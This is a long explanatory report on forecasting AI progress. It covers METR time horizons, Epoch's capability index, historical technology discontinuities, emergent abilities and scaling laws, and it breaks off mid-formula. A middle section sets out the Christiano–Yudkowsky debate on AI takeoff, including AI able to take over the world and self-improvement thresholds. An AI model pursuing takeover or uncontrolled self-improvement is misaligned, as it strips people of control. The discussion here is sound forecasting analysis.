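# Whether AI capability improves steadily or in jumps, and what that means for forecasts of cost and quality

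## What does it mean to call AI progress steady or sudden?

AI progress means that artificial intelligence systems become more capable and cheaper to use. Most measurements are of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, complete long computer tasks on their own. Forecasts for the next year or two mostly extend the recent rate of improvement, so they depend on whether that rate has been steady, has been rising, or has come in jumps. People looking at the same record disagree about this, partly because they plot different things.

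A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. A model release is when a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google makes a version available to users. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. Since releases come one at a time, the public frontier always moves in steps, staying flat for weeks or months and then rising in a day. Some of the apparent suddenness therefore comes from the timing of releases. A developer that ships ten small upgrades in a year may have made the same progress in the laboratory as one that saves everything for a single large release.

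A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models on equal terms. A single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring long-term trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that bad and terrible models both score 0%, good and superb models both score 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. To get round this, two groups have built scales that cover a wider range of ability.

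### Two scales for capability

Epoch AI's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The stitching works through overlap. If some models took tests A and B, and others took tests B and C, then the shared results on B connect A with C even though no model took both. The link between a model and a test is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities:

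expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI number, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve, and e is the constant approximately equal to 2.718. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

The same improvement in capability can look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on another because their slopes differ. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model line that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

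Epoch AI's software estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone. The fit doesn't use release dates, so if the frontier's ECI rises in a straight line over the years, that trend wasn't built into the method. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and the fit determines all other values.

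METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, took a different route and measured models in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, for a human expert, at which a model should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find it, METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, an expert's estimate has to do. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the fall:

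p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, where p is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

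An 8-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster. The person in this comparison is closer to a new hire or freelancer who arrives with no context, so the horizon does not show that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR regards any figure above 16 hours on the 228-task collection as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, from November 2026. That update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable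 Tasks* (2026).

### Five patterns

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time stays constant. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward is a multiplication. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a finite date and so cannot continue until then. METR tried linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better than the others. It did not adopt a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

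A level jump is a one-off gain well above what the past trend predicted, after which the old rate may resume. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate. A forecaster should move the trend line up after a level jump but keep its slope, and change the slope after a trend break. If the forecaster confuses the two, the error in the forecast grows every month.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where one advance in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress without being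 an interesting advance.

### One process, three shapes

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model's 50% horizon is 1 hour today and doubles every 4 months. This pace is plausible, since Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. Suppose also that the chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log2(horizon / task length). Here x is the number of doublings by which the horizon exceeds the task length, negative if it falls short, and the slope is 1. The task in this example needs 8 hours of human work.

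| Month | Doublings since the start | 50% horizon, in hours | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 27% |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 73% |
| 20 | 5 | 32 | 88% |
| 24 | 6 | 64 | 95% |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic axis. The same progress is exponential when measured in hours, with the first four months adding 1 hour and the last four adding 32. The success rate on the 8-hour task barely changes at first, rises 46 percentage points between months 8 and 16, and then levels off. A firm that requires 80% reliability before handing over such jobs would start doing so in month 18, and might reasonably report that the technology had suddenly started to work, even though the model had not suddenly changed.

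Real success curves can be much shallower than this. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.4 per doubling, and at that slope success on the 8-hour task would climb only from about 23% to 77% over the same two years. But an average over many tasks hides what happens on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when a model in METR's data attempted the same task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve. So success on a particular task may well go from never to always between two releases,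 even while the average over similar tasks rises smoothly.

Progress jumps in this example if the model released in month 12 has a horizon of 32 hours where the trend predicted 8. The trend would have reached 32 hours in month 20, so the discontinuity equals eight months of progress at the old rate. If that rate then resumes, the horizon in month 20 is 128 hours. The horizon also reaches 128 hours in month 20 if there is no jump but a trend break in month 12 cuts the doubling time from four months to two. A forecaster who sees only that figure cannot tell which has happened. By month 32, the horizon is 1,024 hours after the jump and 8,192 hours after the trend break.

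The eight months also depend on extrapolating in doublings. Someone who had plotted the first year in plain hours, seen a gain of 7, and drawn a straight line onward would have expected 32 hours to take another three years and five months. AI Impacts leaves the extrapolation to judgement, and here that judgement largely determines whether the same release counts as a modest surprise or a huge one.

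### No natural units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes this complaint about every existing measure of AI. To say that progress is linear or accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Test scores can rank models, but they are a poor measure of the distances between them. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better, but we can't conclude that the first is 50% better.

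The ECI gives distances between models, but Lewis argues that these come from the assumed curve. Under a logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would space the models differently, and the data hardly favour one over another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses about the simplest curve available, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Lewis notes that this version and the logistic one explain almost the same share of the variation in scores (about 0.87 and 0.86). He grants that swapping curves would mainly change the fine detail. He is more concerned that people write new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the scale changes along with the models it measures.

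Hours are a natural unit for human labour, but they may not be one for AI capability. Lewis observes that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points it gains on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in hours. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the shape of the curve is partly due to how long people take. If hours did measure capability directly, he adds, the step from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

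Taking logarithms does not fully solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same height on METR's chart. They also see no reason to expect a straight line for even longer tasks.

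Epoch AI says its ECI scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for instance, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI went with exponential growth in the time horizon. Lewis's argument about "equally impressive" seems stronger, since nothing outside the model determines what the phrase means. But his argument is against statements about capability in general, and a forecaster can still be right or wrong about a specific claim such as "the 50% horizon on these 228 tasks doubled in four months".

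Rates of progress measured on one fixed scale are fairly robust to errors in that scale. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people. The scale also has to stay fixed, which isn't guaranteed when the tests keep changing.

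Dating a milestone requires even less. To find when models first completed 8-hour tasks half the time, we need the tasks and a pass mark, but no measure of how far apart two models are. In the example, the answer is month 12 on every axis. Nguyen and Fithian draw a chart of this kind, plotting the estimated chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against each model's release date.

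Prices already have units. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, although what a customer will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to that customer, not how much more capable the model is. The useful quantity for forecasting cost is the constant-quality price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a fixed level of performance on a given date. Like the dates, it depends on a pass mark, but it doesn't depend on how capability is scaled. If the cheapest model that passes today costs half as much as the cheapest one that passed a year ago, the price has halved.

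## How often has technology jumped, and should AI be different?

One way to estimate the chance of a jump in AI is to count jumps in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, extended until 2020) does this for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. A fair share of the trends had large jumps. But AI Impacts went looking for jumps, and the trends that jumped were often ones few people were trying to improve.

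### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts collected cases from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and the public. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, it offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. For each case, the researchers chose a measure with historical data, judged whether its past looked more like a straight line or an exponential, and compared each new data point with what that curve predicted. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than 10 years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They also classed a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

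Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 had a large jump. Twelve (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of those jumps.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore a large jump for short messages but possibly no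 advance for long ones.

The choice of curve can matter just as much. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Using British warships as a stand-in for all ships, AI Impacts puts the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve.

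Because of how it found its cases, AI Impacts treats 32% as a loose upper bound on the share of ordinary trends that contain a large, robust jump. Some of the trends cover short periods, so the survey may also have missed a few jumps. Such jumps happened about once per thousand years of an average trend, but they accounted for 14% of the average trend's progress.

The survey is hard to apply to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress and counts only those of at least ten years. If a capability doubles every four months, a ten-year jump means 30 doublings at once, a gain of about a billionfold. Computer chess counts as smooth despite its five-year advance in 2007. So does image recognition, where AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long. A one-year jump would make a company's budget for the next year badly wrong, but the survey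 does not count jumps that small. It is decent evidence against a jump of decades but provides little evidence about a jump of months.

Grace's most useful finding for a forecaster may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with jumps. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the ability to carry electricity without resistance. The jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a real jump should also raise the forecast for the years that follow.

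### The case for a worse version first

The theoretical dispute is about "takeoff", the transition from AI with a modest influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this transition will be continuous. He reasoned that a worse version of an invention is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very useful, so somebody will build and sell it first. The argument relies on people being willing to fund the weaker version. If a developer could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody would have found it worth raising half as much for an AI that merely transforms the economy.

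Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. History fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period four times as long, and found apparent cases only before 3000 BC.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate. He accepts that every invention has precursors, but rejects the inference that nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have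 most of what a human brain has, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the neutron population to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while a factor of 1.001, only 0.2% higher, multiplies it by about 22,000. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold for an AI that can improve its own design, with improvements dying out below it and compounding above it.

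Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution selected for survival and offspring, not for the ability to do science, and that things nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, will be optimising for usefulness directly. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the sharing of inventions. Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters what evolution was selecting for. He argues that a fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up a huge range of abilities, so changes of that kind exist and someone may find one. His argument establishes that this is possible, but not how likely AI developers are to find such a change before weaker systems have spread through the economy.

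### Smooth inputs, sudden outputs

The survey gives Christiano's point about optimisation some support. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, such as the size of ships, that are good to have but not the purpose of the work. Eleven of these had a large jump, while none of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose did. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 227 years in the altitude record. The army was apparently trying to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away rather than compete on altitude. Nuclear weapons were very powerful per kilogram but not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. Still, six trends is very few, and Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

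Christiano also argues that if a new method improves faster than an old one, it should overtake when the two are level, so the record should start rising faster but not jump. Atlantic crossings show how this can fail. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909, but to cross the ocean an aeroplane had to fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Speed and range both improved year by year. By 1919 aeroplanes could fly far enough, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

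Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way must reach around 7,000 knots to travel between continents, so the first success was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin if aircraft were still far slower. Grace points out that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this. In AI, the reliability a firm requires before it delegates a job might play the same role as range, and a forecaster who measures success rates while they are still below that threshold can tell when AI is getting close to it.

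Spending can jump as well. The project that built the first nuclear weapons cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Christiano explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go, in the same way. He says a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard, which produced a jump worth perhaps a few years of progress. He told Yudkowsky that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if AI research spending ever went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

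So the disagreement is largely about how crowded the decisive field will be. In a later exchange (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Christiano says that giant jumps are surprising where many people are already making steady progress, and that valuable fields usually attract many people. The two tested these expectations on EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari games from very little play. By one outside estimate, its predecessor would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano was not very surprised, because few people were working on the problem and he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold. Yudkowsky replied that powerful AI might come from a similarly neglected area. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening, and said that a major AI application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field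 would seriously challenge it.

### What they predicted

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on and never settled on terms. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a massive leap within two years. His forecast was so wide that steady growth could not prove it wrong, but Christiano's main complaint was that, for the same reason, it deserved little credit if something dramatic happened.

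Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended ordinary history. Yudkowsky doubted it, mainly because he expects regulation to keep even very capable AI out of most of the economy, though he allowed that it could happen. It is too early to count this prediction, or the one about doublings, against either man. Christiano's third forecast was that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, but Nvidia later became the world's most valuable company. Yudkowsky had made no competing prediction, so he gets no credit for Christiano's miss.

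Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the prediction had come true. Yudkowsky had thought this outcome twice as likely, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour him two to one. If no system had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

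Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard", or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. He planned a smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the four years from 2022 and still could not solve the hardest problems. He also explained that the contest was a poor test of continuity because there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had worked on automated theorem proving, and little money depended on it. His theory allows for a jump under those conditions. AI had also reached silver-medal standard in 2024, though with far more time for some problems than human contestants get, and silver followed by gold a year later looks more like fast, gradual progress than a jump. The result counts against Christiano's estimate of when AI would win gold, but only slightly against his belief that progress is gradual.

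The evidence from programming tends to support his view. He had expected coding models to become more useful fairly smoothly, with the size of each step depending on when developers chose to release something. The exponential trend in METR's time horizons, which are based largely on software tasks, fits that expectation. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because progress may be smooth until AI reaches his threshold and then change suddenly. Training experiments can at least show whether particular abilities appear abruptly as models grow.

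Even if Christiano is completely right that AI will improve continuously, the transition could still be fast. He described a world in which AI doubles the speed of all AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a model by Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. A firm that revised its forecast every January would update it only about three times in that period.

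## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers can test this by training a series of models that differ only in size or amount of training, then giving every model the same tasks. Few researchers dispute that the average error in predicting text falls smoothly as models grow. Scores on particular tasks are less regular, and some stay near zero through several tenfold increases in computing power before they climb. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether the climb comes from a change in the models or from the way people score the answers.

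### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 means that this probability was typically e^(−2.2), or about 11%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used for training. Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. In the form that most researchers now use, the loss is

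L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from smaller training runs.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget of C operations forces a choice between a larger model and more text. The best choice keeps the two fractions in proportion, and the formula then reduces to a power law in computing power:

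L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

If a and b were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and each tenfold increase in computing power would remove 29% of the remaining loss above E.

Such a law describes one way of training, and a better way can produce better results than the law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers with more computing power should use it mainly to train larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports tests on over 400 models and concludes that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The researchers checked this by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on four times as much data with the same amount of computing power. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

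The smooth curve also depends on careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. So an erratic curve from a handful of small models may show only that the models were poorly tuned.

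The loss can fall smoothly even if some skills appear suddenly, because it is an average over every token in the text. If a model suddenly acquired a skill that cut its loss from 3 to 0 on one token in 100,000, the average would fall by 0.00003, too little to notice on the curve.

### Abilities that small models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples and compared models by training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then did far better at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in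 57 subjects, three model families did no better than guessing up to about 10^22 FLOP, but did much better than guessing at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an instructive case for forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model without the design changes they had proposed, and it beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's scores had been flat across the whole range its developers could test, which gave them little basis for predicting how a larger model would do.

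Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold is not fixed for a given ability, since better data, for example, can lower it. MMLU results support this. A 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA line later outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on that benchmark with less training compute.

### The case that scoring creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gave a simpler explanation. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

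| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, the average number of wrong tokens falls from five to two, but the score rises by only 11 percentage points. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% removes only another one and a half errors, yet adds 49 points. A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter, because a model with an expected score of 0.1% would get exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

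Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first gave two arithmetic tasks, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, to four GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. When they returned to whole-answer scoring with many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

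Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. Two of those methods, exact match with the right answer and choosing the right multiple-choice option, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had listed as emergent. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared.

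Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks became steadily better at recognising handwritten characters as they grew. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified several characters in a row correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This is strong evidence that the way answers were scored produced many of the reported jumps. The jumps still matter, since a customer who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. But a forecaster might have anticipated them by measuring something finer than whether the whole answer was right. Wei and colleagues had already made part of this point. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was improving even in models whose scores had not moved, but they could not use this to predict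 the model size at which scores would rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities. Their arithmetic shows how whole-answer scoring exaggerates an improvement in p, but p itself could still rise abruptly, and it takes experiments to find out whether it does.

### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted ability against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks at intervals during training. At a given loss, the three models had almost the same scores. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tasks were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart and two sets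 of mathematical word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability can rise by any small amount, yet it showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they point out that this can be misleading. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets its best Brier score, 0.75, by giving each option 25%. A model that stops making confident wrong guesses moves towards 0.75 without having learned any of the answers, so a smooth Brier curve is weaker evidence of growing ability than it looks.

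Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, which is closer to a change in the trend than to a sudden jump in level. The threshold is hard to use in a forecast because nobody knows where it is until some model has crossed it. Other developers also can't compare their own loss with the 2.2 figure, because it applies only to the study's text and tokenization.

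Loss is a much worse predictor of ability when models have learned from different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from six families on hard reasoning tests. The rank correlation between the models' loss on general web text and their test results was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

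Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successes grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump, and large models are so expensive that researchers usually train only one of each size.

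Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers using 80 different random seeds and trained each version on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some versions scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not give a valid option, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all versions scored about 25% or more. The two groups remained visible when they scored the smaller model by its loss on the MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. However, the ability tested was mostly answering in the right format, and resetting the last layers is not the same as training a model from scratch. It is unclear how much seeds matter for the largest models. If they do matter, an expected score of 50% might mean an even chance of getting a model that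 can do the task or one that can't.

Some tasks require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, cannot solve with too few layers, however its answers are scored. But this result applies to networks that must answer at once. A model that writes out intermediate steps can do more work in sequence, so the limit may matter less for today's reasoning models.

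Small networks can also change abruptly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same moment. Warning signs may precede even an abrupt change. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and recorded when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed first. Its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the networks would acquire induction, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. Howe could make this prediction because researchers had already worked out how induction arises, but nobody knows which signs to look for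 with most abilities that a business would pay for.

### Predicting scores before training

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). The other 28 fell into five irregular types. In four of these, scores got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, were noisy, or had no trend. Only the fifth, which they call breakthrough scaling, resembles an emergent ability.

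The 39% figure depends as much on that set of experiments as on the tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved along a smooth curve, while the other's scores rose and fell. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable, and some later results are more encouraging.

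Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores on 12 benchmarks straight from training compute. They kept the data and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and used the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

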